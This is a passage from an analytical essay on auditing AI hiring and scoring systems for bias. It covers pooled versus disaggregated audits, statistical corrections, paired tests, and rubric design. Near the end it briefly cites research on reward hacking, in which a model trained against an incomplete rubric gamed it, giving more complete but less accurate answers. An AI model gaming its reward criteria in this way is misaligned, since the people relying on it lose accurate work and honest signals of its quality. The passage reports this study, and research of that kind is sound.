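The admissions criteria were probably less vulnerable to this than the image concepts. Experts chose the criteria, most of which recorded facts from transcripts, and the language model that scored them had not been trained on the biased scores. Tong and colleagues used concepts that a language model had generated, and scored each one only by how well it matched the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that a model of this type had strong leakage of hidden information because its final step used continuous concept scores.

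Some hidden information may be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and that a model limited to such a list can lose a lot of accuracy. For example, a model that identifies animals without a concept for scales will struggle with reptiles unless its other concepts carry some information about scales. This is a good argument when the training labels are correct, but if they are biased, information from outside the list can make the model better at reproducing the bias, as it did when Isley and colleagues combined the embeddings with the criteria.

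Good predictions also make the problem hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that features can be accurate and still carry hidden information. An employer could adapt its test, which trains a model only on features known to be irrelevant. If sub-scores for forklift driving and laboratory safety helped predict who was hired for payroll jobs in the past, they would probably be carrying information about something besides those skills.

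### Less bias and easier auditing

Isley and colleagues measured how much bias each model inherited, but not how easily an auditor could find it. They tested every model from outside by comparing overall scores for male and female versions of applications, which revealed the embedding model's bias without any sub-scores.

The criteria could still help an auditor because, unlike the numbers in an embedding, each has a stated meaning. In the experiment that favoured certain subjects, an auditor could look up the weight for a business degree and ask why it was so high. But a model with 811 inputs is hard to interpret, particularly when related inputs split the weight between them, as grades in calculus and in mathematics generally might.

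Tong and colleagues' model correctly recognised a photograph of someone frying food, and the concepts that contributed most were sensible, such as a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed to the answer, and when the researchers kept only the 25 largest contributions, the model changed its answer to "cooking". The other 307 were individually small and hard to interpret, but together they had about as much influence as the top eight. An auditor who read only the largest contributions would have found a convincing explanation that did not account for the decision.

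To test whether criteria make auditing easier, researchers could plant different biases in the past scores, some based on gender and others on subjects or work history. They would give one group of auditors the criteria model with its weights and another group the embedding model, without telling either group what they had planted. They could then compare how often each group found the bias, identified its source and proposed a correction that worked.

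## Can an overall audit and a finer audit disagree?

An auditor can make an audit finer by dividing the question (comparing sub-scores instead of totals) or the data (examining each job, employer or group of applicants separately). Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in total scores or in pooled data, so an auditor who divides only the question or only the data may still miss a bias.

Suppose a system scores applicants for jobs as mechanics and care assistants on technical skill and communication, with equal weights. Equal numbers of men and women apply for each job. The table shows the men's average score minus the women's:

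| Job | Technical skill | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Care assistant | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Both jobs** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

An auditor who has the sub-scores but combines the two jobs finds no gap. One who separates the jobs but has only total scores finds a gap in each, but can't tell which question caused it. An auditor needs to separate both the jobs and the sub-scores to see that the technical skill scores cause the gaps and the communication scores partly offset them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which is about hiring in Japan, reports both kinds of breakdown, by scoring dimension and by whether men or women dominate the role.

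### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The largest real example of dividing the data comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found that the algorithms met the threshold.

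Bommasani and colleagues then applied the four-fifths threshold and their significance test position by position, because US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

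To explain how pooling can conceal this, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
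| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| **Both jobs** | **100 of 200** | **100 of 200** | **1.00** |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, against different groups, but the pooled ratio is perfect.

Opposite gaps like these probably explain little of what happened at pymetrics, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. More likely, positions with large gaps were averaged with many that had small ones. Grouping similar jobs did not prevent this. In computing and mathematical occupations, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact against them.

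Pooling can also create a gap that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose a warehouse job accepts 60% of both male and female applicants, and an office job accepts 20% of both. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the office, then 52 of the 100 men are accepted but 28 of the 100 women. The pooled ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.54, even though the ratio for each job is 1.0. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An employer might still ask why so few women apply to the warehouse, but changing the scoring questions would not help.

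The pymetrics study found gaps in particular positions, but it did not trace them to particular games or the traits those games were meant to measure. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell how much of each gap had a job-related reason.

### Opposite gaps by occupation

In November 2026, PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study of resumes that language models both wrote and assessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models generated 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations in the main experiment, with the candidate's gender chosen at random. The gap between men's and women's screening scores, averaged over all the occupations, was close to zero.

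The average hid gaps in opposite directions. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. In a simulation of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

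An employer who saw only the average would have no reason to adjust the scores, and one who saw only the male-dominated occupations might adjust them wrongly. Raising all women's scores by 2.7% would roughly close the gap in those occupations but double women's advantage in the female-dominated ones. Instructing the models worked no better, since asking them to be gender-neutral changed little and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

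Unlike the gender gaps in scores, the gaps in salary recommendations did not cancel out. When the models knew the candidate's gender, they recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. An overall audit of the same models would therefore have found a gap in recommended pay but not in scores.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School comments that an AI can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That goes further than the published figures, which cover only the most segregated occupations. A gap that favours men at one extreme and women at the other is probably small in some occupations in between. He also suggests that the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, which is plausible because studies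 of different occupations could reach opposite conclusions. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), for example, used Mexican CVs and found gender effects in opposite directions for truck drivers and nurses.

Gaps can also run in the same direction in every occupation. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), 22 models chose between a CV with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs could not explain a preference. The models favoured women's names in every occupation tested, so an overall audit and an audit by occupation would have agreed on the direction of the gap.

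### Large effects on a few applicants

Sometimes dividing the data by job or group still reveals no bias, because a name helps some members of a group and harms others. *Bias in the Tails* describes an experiment in which four models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented resumes. Each resume appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The first three sentences of each summary stated facts from the resume, and the fourth explained how well the applicant's experience suited the job.

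On average, the names made almost no difference. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, in summaries of roughly 100 words, and average tone differed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The differences linked to names were mainly in how the summaries evaluated the applicant, and were concentrated in a small number of extreme cases. When a model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could change the decision, but not consistently for or against any group. The researchers call this symmetric instability.

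For example, suppose changing a man's name to a woman's raises the scores of 10 resumes by 20 points, lowers another 10 by 20 points, and leaves the other 980 unchanged. The average effect is zero. To notice the problem, an auditor has to count the large changes, which affect 2% of the resumes.

The auditor also has to check that the name caused the changes. The researchers ran each prompt twice and found that the wording differed more between names than between repeated runs. But they had set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which leaves little random variation between runs. A stricter check is to compare two names from the same group. If replacing "Emily" with "Anne" changes as many scores as replacing it with "Lakisha", the model is probably reacting to any small change in the text, not to race. That is still unfair to the applicants who lose points, but the employer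 would need to fix it by making the scoring more stable, not by removing a racial bias.

### Fair parts and an unfair system

The opposite can also happen, where every part of a system passes its own audit but the complete system fails. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that parts can each meet a definition of fairness and still form a system that doesn't. One definition they used requires a system to give similar people similar chances.

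Suppose two applicants are similar enough that, under this definition, their chances of success may differ by at most 0.1. At each of three independent stages, one has a 0.9 chance of passing and the other has a 0.8 chance. Each stage meets the definition, but their chances of passing all three are about 0.73 (0.9³) and 0.51 (0.8³), a difference of 0.22, which exceeds the limit.

Parts of a hiring system can also interact in ways that testing each part separately would not show. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations on hiring systems assembled from several suppliers' products. They argue that a resume parser, which turns a resume into database fields, can be unbiased by itself but contribute to discrimination when combined with a certain ranking algorithm and cutoff.

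Their paper is a review and doesn't measure such a case, but one is easy to construct. Suppose one company's parser records career breaks accurately for both men and women, and another company's scoring tool subtracts points for a recorded break. The second company tested its tool with a different parser that doesn't record breaks, so the tool subtracted no points and its scores showed no gender gap. An employer buys both products and sets a cutoff that every applicant would reach without the penalty but none can reach with it. If 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have had a break, 90 men and 60 women pass, and the impact ratio is 0.67.

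The PNAS study measured two sources of bias in one process. The models scored the same resume differently when the stated gender changed. They had also written men's and women's resumes differently, and the wording affected the scores. Even without names, pronouns or other direct signs of gender, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time. Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience made the resumes more alike, but did not remove the bias in scoring. An employer that tested only its screening model, by changing the name on otherwise identical resumes, would miss the effect of the wording.

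Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies cooperate, none of them can see enough to audit the combined system. This seems too pessimistic about detecting bias, since a correspondence test of the complete system needs only the final decisions. Locating the bias is harder because it requires the output of each stage. In the example, the employer could see from those outputs that the parser's output was accurate and that the gap first appeared in the scores. The employer could then replace one part at a time and repeat the test. It would also have to test again after updates, since a supplier may change a parser or retrain a model at any time.

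### False alarms

Each division of the questions or the data adds tests, and some of them will appear to find bias by chance. Suppose a system asks 40 questions and an auditor makes four group comparisons on each, such as women with men and three minority groups with White applicants. That makes 160 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real gap. If none of the 160 gaps is real, the auditor should still expect

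160 × 0.05 = 8

false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or more than 99.9%. Halo makes the sub-scores move together, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters, but the expected number would still be eight. A cluster could easily look like a real pattern of bias.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 160 tests must then meet a threshold of 0.05 / 160, or about 0.0003, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms to at most 5%. The Holm correction, which *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* uses, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the strongest result, divides 0.05 by 159 for the next strongest, and continues in this way until a result fails.

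Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tolerates some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the results. It puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.) With m tests, it compares the kth smallest p-value with

(k / m) × 0.05,

finds the largest k for which the p-value is below this limit, and accepts that result and all the stronger ones. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

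The correction reduced the number of positions found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of 772. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to six, out of 748. Some of the excluded gaps may be real, because a correction that removes false alarms also removes real gaps with weak evidence. The researchers point out that regulators might reasonably investigate a single position based on its uncorrected result.

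Choosing the comparisons in advance also helps. An auditor who searches through jobs, age groups and questions until something looks unfair has effectively run a test for every comparison tried, even if the report mentions only one. The PNAS researchers registered their experimental design beforehand, as Josep Curto notes in comments for SMC España. An auditor who has already looked at the data can instead check any suspicious gaps on new applications. Retesting all eight expected false alarms at the 5% level would leave an average of 0.4.

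### How many applicants a finer audit needs

A stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect, so the auditor needs more applicants. For two groups of equal size, the number required from each is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here d is the standardised gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. For a single test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, so detecting a gap of 0.2 takes

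2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

people from each group. With a Bonferroni correction for 160 tests, z₁ rises to about 3.6 and the number rises to about 990.

Dividing the data usually requires far more applicants than dividing the question. If an auditor tests ten questions for one job and corrects for ten tests, about 670 people from each group are enough, because every applicant answers all ten questions. If the auditor tests one question for ten jobs, each job needs its own 670 people from each group, or about 6,700 from each group in total.

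Few employers have enough applicants for one job to test it reliably for bias. Even at pymetrics, where the average position attracted about 2,400 applications, only about 90 came from people who had identified themselves as Black. If a position recommends 58% of White applicants and the true rate for Black applicants is 0.8 times that, an auditor would need about 280 people from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, even without correcting for other tests. The study therefore probably missed some positions with real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues also expect their figures to be too low because most applicants did not state their race, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had stated it.

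An overall test can be better at detecting gaps that are small but widespread. Suppose women score 0.1 standard deviations lower on all 40 questions, and the average correlation between the answers is 0.2. Because small gaps accumulate, the gap in the total is about 0.21 standard deviations, which an auditor can detect with about 350 people from each group. Detecting a gap of 0.1 on a single question, after correcting for 160 tests, would take about 4,000 from each group. With 500 men and 500 women, the auditor would probably find bias in the total but in few or none of the questions. An auditor should therefore test the total first, and should not conclude that individual questions are fair because their results aren't significant.

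### Why paired tests need fewer cases

Most of the variation in applicants' scores comes from differences in their qualifications. When an auditor compares different men and women, this variation can hide a small gap in their scores. A correspondence test scores the same application under two names, so the qualifications cancel out. Any remaining difference comes from the name and random variation in the scoring.

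The number of pairs required is approximately

n = 2(1 − r)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where r is the correlation between the scores of the two versions. If r is 0.9, the auditor needs only a tenth as many pairs as applicants per group in an ordinary comparison. For a gap of 0.2 and 80% power, the numbers are:

| Tests to correct for | Real applicants per group | Pairs, if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 39 |
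| 160 (40 questions, 4 comparisons) | 990 | 99 |
| 1,600 (the same for each of 10 jobs) | 1,250 per job | 125 per job |

The saving depends on consistent scoring. If the two versions' scores had a correlation of only 0.5, the auditor would need half as many pairs as applicants per group, rather than a tenth. Low correlation could be a problem with products like those Privacy International tested, which gave different scores to identical CVs.

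When the system gives only a yes or no, a pair provides evidence about the direction of bias only if the two versions get different answers. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs, and 970 of them get the same answer for both versions. In the other 30, the man's version succeeds 22 times and the woman's 8 times. The test statistic is (22 − 8) / √30 ≈ 2.6, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the answers rarely differ, the auditor needs many pairs to collect enough disagreements, which is one reason to test sub-scores or total scores where they are available.

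Even a large paired study can be too small to divide finely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* spread its 24,024 pairs for race over 6,006 job postings, so each posting had only four pairs. The data are enough to compare broad types of job, but not individual postings. The PNAS experiment had 60 resumes for each combination of model and occupation, so its results for groups of similar occupations are more reliable than a result for one model in one occupation would be.

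Paired tests make it practical to check every question for every job, because an employer can create more pairs even for a job with few real applicants. The employer still needs data on real applicants to find a neutral requirement that excludes more women than men, but it can limit the number of tests by choosing a few important requirements before looking at the results.

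## What is lost when a judgement is divided into criteria?

Every sub-score can be accurate and unbiased while the employer still rejects the wrong people, because the questions may leave out something that matters or include something that shouldn't count. Dividing a judgement can also make it less accurate.

### Is a divided judgement more accurate?

The closest comparisons come from grading AI answers and essays. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) describes a method developed at Apple for choosing the better of two AI answers. A model first makes an overall choice for each of 1,985 pairs where the right choice is known. It then writes questions based on its mistakes, and the system sorts the questions into 25 topics. For each new pair, the model selects the relevant topics and answers each of their questions with A, B or "not applicable". A majority vote decides the final choice.

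They compared this with a single overall choice, made after some written reasoning, on 1,000 other pairs:

| Model | Correct with one overall choice | Correct with sub-questions | Pairs on which the sub-questions tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

Only the strongest model roughly matched its own overall choices, and the other two did significantly worse. The accuracy figures also leave out ties, on which the overall choice was still right more than two thirds of the time. If a coin toss settled every tie, the gap would grow from 1.2 to about 1.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.5 to about 6.3 for Qwen.

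In return, the method records the model's vote on each question, so a person can check the votes one at a time. With ten questions per topic, it takes about 282 model calls per pair instead of one, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with two questions per topic.

The method did worse on reasoning and code, because small questions about an answer can't establish whether a program runs or a derivation is valid. It also sometimes included questions that didn't apply. Questions about refusing dangerous requests raised accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5% on one set of harmful prompts, but lowered it by about a quarter on harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. An employer that uses one list of questions for every vacancy similarly risks including questions that don't apply to some of the jobs.

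*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, compares applying criteria all at once with applying them separately. It recommends a "single rubric" method over more elaborate ones. The model receives the full scoring guide that human experts used, with a description of what earns each score, and applies it in one request. Despite the method's name, a single rubric can contain many criteria, and the guide for the study's biology answers listed up to 22 separate items. The recommendation seems to give clearer support to broad judgements, but the study doesn't test a verdict without criteria.

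The table gives the range of average errors across five models, as a percentage of the scoring scale:

| Material | Full guide in one request | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% |
| AI replies to harmful requests | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% |
| Biology answers | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% |

On biology, the three smaller models made fewer errors when they judged one criterion at a time. Everywhere else, every model did better with the full rubric, though sometimes only slightly. The headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is larger than most of these differences because it is the full rubric's gain over weaker graders, not over separate criteria.

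The design put separate criteria at a disadvantage in two ways. The experts had given each essay one overall score, so a method that also gives one overall score was closer to what they did. For the essays and harmful requests, Dev and colleagues fitted the weights to artificial examples written by a model. They think these examples did not represent the real material well.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) argues for dividing the judgement because an overall score has to combine many considerations in one number and so needs a strong model. The biology results fit that argument, but the *SESSE* results do not, since the weaker models lost the most from dividing. An employer therefore has no reason to expect separate questions to be more accurate, and should test both designs on applications for which it knows the better candidate.

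### Model and human ratings in hiring

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) tested separate criteria on 736 real resumes. The researchers settled on four criteria after interviewing three recruitment experts. GPT-4 Turbo and four trained students then rated each resume from 1 to 5 against the requirements in the job posting. On a sample of 60 resumes, the students' ratings closely matched those of the experts.

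The model's ratings matched the students' much less closely. The correlation was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certificates. Agreement was lowest on certificates, which sounds like the most factual of the four criteria.

The disagreement over certificates came mostly from how the question was asked. Many jobs required no certificate. For these jobs, the students gave applicants without one a 3, meaning that they met the requirements, while GPT-4 gave similar applicants a 1. In a sample of 198 resumes with large disagreements, the model's certificate rating matched the students' exactly in 34 cases. After the researchers spelled out the task and scoring criteria, it matched in 108. The same change barely helped with work experience, where matches rose from 65 to 70.

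An ambiguity like this can create a gap between groups. On certificates, GPT-4's ratings of men and women differed by 0.38 standard deviations, while the students' differed by 0.03. One gender may have listed certificates more often, so giving a 1 to everybody without a certificate would have produced a gap even where the job required none. GPT-4's gaps were not larger in general. Out of 20 comparisons between groups, the gap was significantly larger in the model's ratings once and in the students' ratings twice.

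A study of future school principals gives a more favourable picture. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six models score answers about how to hire teachers. The people answering were not applying for a job, but the task resembles scoring an interview. The table shows agreement on the written answers, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers:

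| What the scorers judged | Human scorers with one another | Best model with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two teachers the person would hire | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| How convincing the reasoning was, from 1 to 5 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whether the person prioritised each of six factors, yes or no | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The human scorers agreed less on the yes/no questions than on the quality of the reasoning, which is a much broader judgement. This is partly statistical, because some of the six factors rarely came up and left little variation to agree on. But deciding whether someone "appears to prioritize" school culture also takes interpretation, even when the answer is only yes or no. The comparison between the models and the human scorers somewhat favours the models, because each model's score was an average of ten attempts.

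Rubin and Grissom also checked whether the models treated answers differently by race or sex. Most differences were small and not statistically significant, but Rubin and Grissom measured them relative to the human scores, so this check would not find a bias that the models shared with the human scorers.

### What the list leaves out

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows how dividing a judgement can hide an omission. Models compared answers with a reference text and had to notice when an answer was correct but covered only half of the reference. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, about 47% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

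Checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as an overall judgement when the fault was a false statement rather than an omission. It also did slightly better on 60 examples that Zhang had labelled by a looser standard of completeness. The best way to divide a judgement therefore depends on the kind of fault the employer wants to catch.

A hiring system that checks each claim on a resume could easily miss that a required qualification is absent, while one that checks the resume against each of the job's requirements would detect the gap. But an employer's list of requirements may be incomplete, whereas Zhang's reference text was complete by definition.

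Suppose the payroll employer asks three questions, one of which is whether the applicant has been in paid work without a break for the past five years. Two people apply. One has worked continuously, and the other spent two years caring for a parent while running a local charity's payroll as a volunteer.

| Narrow question | Weight | Continuous worker | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software | 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
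| Tax rules | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Unbroken employment | 0.3 | 10 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **7.9** | **6.8** |

With a cutoff of 7, the carer doesn't get an interview, although she knows more about both software and tax. Every score is correct, and a correspondence test would find no bias.

The same question lowers the scores of people who stopped work because of illness or disability. If 25% of women and 10% of men have had a break, and each break takes 6 points off the answer, women lose an average of 0.27 points relative to men (0.15 × 6 × 0.3). An auditor can find this effect by comparing the sub-scores of men and women, but can't make the same comparison for carers or disabled people if the employer doesn't know which applicants belong to those groups.

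Whether a question about career breaks belongs on the list of criteria depends on whether breaks predict worse work. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research that found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning to work, but reports that no published study is known to establish whether people who have taken breaks perform as well once hired. An employer that gives unbroken employment a weight of 0.3 is therefore assuming that breaks predict worse work. The harm may be considerable, since *Decision Traces* (2026) cites research showing that automated filters systematically exclude qualified people, whom it calls "hidden workers".

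Another fault is that the list has no question about whether the applicant has ever run a payroll, paid or unpaid. If that question replaced the one about unbroken employment, and the continuous worker scored 7 on it and the carer 9, their totals would be 7.0 and 8.3, and both would get an interview. An auditor can use the sub-scores to calculate how much each question on the list contributed, but not to find a question that the employer left out.

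A model making a broad judgement may or may not count the charity work, but a formula with no question about it can't. An auditor can test either system by adding the charity work to a resume and checking whether the score changes, but only if the auditor thinks to test for it.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes a system for writing criteria for AI answers, including a procedure that could help find missing criteria. A model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current list, an independent reviewer says what is still missing, and another step turns valid objections into new criteria. An employer could invent an applicant with full marks on every question and ask experienced payroll managers what they would still want to know. *Rubricon* warns that a reviewer may object to an answer only because it takes a different approach from the reviewer's own. Managers who all followed the same career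 path could likewise object to an applicant only because the applicant followed a different one.

The employer could also have people read a random sample of rejected applications in full, without seeing the scores. If they keep finding strong candidates with the same unrecorded experience, the list lacks a question about it.

### Whoever writes the questions

An assessor who gives one overall score decides what matters. With narrow questions and a fixed rule, whoever writes them makes most of those decisions, and can still choose criteria that suit a favoured kind of candidate.

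Besides choosing the topics, whoever writes the questions has to decide what score an applicant gets when the resume doesn't answer a question. The disagreement about certificates came from this decision. The number of questions on each topic also matters. If a system counts every answer equally, five questions about office experience and one about tax knowledge give office experience five times the weight, whatever the employer intended.

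Even when a standard is agreed, the way it is divided into criteria can change the scores. Dev and colleagues had models turn the same essay guide into different sets of criteria, then tested the sets on 85 artificial essays. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the criteria and GPT-4o mini graded the essays, the average error was 10.1% of the scale with three criteria of two parts each, and 18.5% with three criteria of four parts each. With so few essays, some of the difference may be due to chance.

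An auditor who sees only the final list of questions can't tell why they were chosen. The first document to ask for is the job analysis, and each question should correspond to a task or skill in it. A question about unbroken employment, for example, would be hard to connect to any task in a payroll department.

The auditor should also see the drafts and the rejected criteria, because the final list doesn't show what alternatives existed. Suppose the employer tried two versions of a question on last year's applicants. "Years of paid payroll work" produced a gap of 0.5 points between men and women, and "has run a monthly payroll, paid or unpaid" produced a gap of 0.1. If both predicted performance equally well and the employer kept the version with the larger gap, it needs to explain why.

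The records should show who wrote each question, when, and whether they had already seen the applicants. If a model suggested the criteria, the records should also include its instructions and the suggestions that were rejected. Lee and colleagues warn that questions based on a model's mistakes may encode systematic biases, and advise auditing these questions before any high-stakes use. Weights fitted to past decisions need a similar audit.

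### Does a detailed scorecard give false assurance?

A table of sub-scores with a total to one decimal place looks more objective than a recruiter's opinion. Critics can argue that this makes it more dangerous, because a manager who has checked the dates and the arithmetic may stop asking whether the dates should count. Rubin and Grissom found the models' scores reliable but warn against treating such scores as "a shield of objectivity to hide behind", especially in high-stakes decisions.

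Raters can also agree closely on a total score while disagreeing on one of its criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that raters using a Korean writing rubric had an agreement of 0.82 on the total score, but only 0.23 on how natural the Korean sounded. Someone who saw only the first figure would be too confident in what the total implied about natural phrasing.

But outsiders can dispute a scorecard's assumptions. The carer can object that unbroken employment has a weight of 0.3, and the employer then has to defend that number or change it. She can also point out that none of the three questions covers her charity work. With only an overall score of 6.8, she wouldn't know whether her career break had counted against her or whether her charity work had counted at all.

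This is the stronger argument when the employer discloses the questions and weights and somebody can make it respond. If the list stays confidential, applicants can't dispute it, and the employer still appears rigorous. Disclosing the list to an auditor alone helps only if the auditor's task includes questioning the criteria as well as checking the scores. None of these studies measured whether scorecards make managers or auditors less critical, so the size of that danger is unknown.

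### Recruiters who override the total

Recruiters can undo a fair scoring system by making exceptions. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reach the cutoff. Recruiters then advance 10 men who scored below the cutoff and reject 5 women who reached it. In total, 50 men and 35 women advance, an impact ratio of 0.70, but an audit that checked only who reached the cutoff would find no gap.

Exceptions may also lead to worse hires. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a 2018 study in which firms had worse hiring outcomes when people did not follow an algorithm's suggestions. In its own data, recruiters' implicit preferences among the applicants they interviewed did not predict who would be hired, while the algorithms' scores did.

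But a recruiter would also use an override to help the carer. If employers forbid all exceptions, they lose one of the few ways to correct an incomplete list of criteria. They would do better to require a written reason for every override and audit the overrides by group. If several recruiters make exceptions for unpaid payroll experience, the employer should add a question about it, so that it counts for every applicant who has it and not only those whose recruiter noticed.

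However, the AI system can influence the people who review its scores. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which biased AI recommendations changed people's decisions. A recruiter who sees the 6.8 before reading the carer's resume may look for reasons to agree with the score, so at least some reviewers should read applications before they see the totals.

### Applicants who write to the criteria

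Once applicants know the questions, they can write their resumes to match, which can make scores more accurate. An applicant who knows that unpaid payroll work counts will mention it, and one who has managed a team will say how large it was.

Dividing a judgement into criteria can also raise scores without any improvement in the applicant. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a list of criteria left out important faults, training a model to satisfy it made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and worse overall. Applicants don't respond to incentives exactly as a model in training does, but a list that rewards mentioning a skill gives them a similar reason to mention it whether or not they have it.

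Criteria about presentation are particularly easy to satisfy. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of the AI essays' 18-point lead over the students'. An employer that scores layout and grammar might similarly reward applicants for using a writing tool. With sub-scores, the employer can at least see which criteria give those applicants an advantage and reduce their weight.

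Applicants also don't all find out about the criteria. People with a friend at the company or a paid career adviser may learn which words to use, while others with the same experience describe it differently and score lower. The employer can reduce this advantage by putting the questions on the application form, so that every applicant knows what counts. For example: "Have you run a monthly payroll, paid or unpaid? Say where, when and for how many employees." Showing applicants the questions also makes false claims easier to write, so the employer should use references or a short payroll exercise to confirm the answers that decide who gets hired.

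## Does discrimination law examine the parts or the whole?

In the United States, an employer can lose a discrimination case over one step of its selection process even when the process as a whole favoured the group that complained. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Connecticut refused to consider anyone for promotion to permanent welfare supervisor who had not passed a written test. The opinion gives the pass and promotion rates, a lawyer gave the numbers who passed at the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument, and a 1983 article from the Cato Institute gives the numbers promoted:

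| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| **Promoted overall** | **11 of 48 (22.9%)** | **35 of 259 (13.5%)** | **1.70** |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. Connecticut argued that its final promotion results, the "bottom line", were a complete defence. Five of the nine justices disagreed, holding that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. Promoting other Black candidates therefore did not make up for excluding these four with a test that might have had nothing to do with the job. The four dissenters thought that a claim based on group statistics should fail when the group did well overall, and warned that employers might abandon tests or resort to quotas.

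The Court did not rule that the test was unlawful. Connecticut could still defend it by proving that it measured something the job required.

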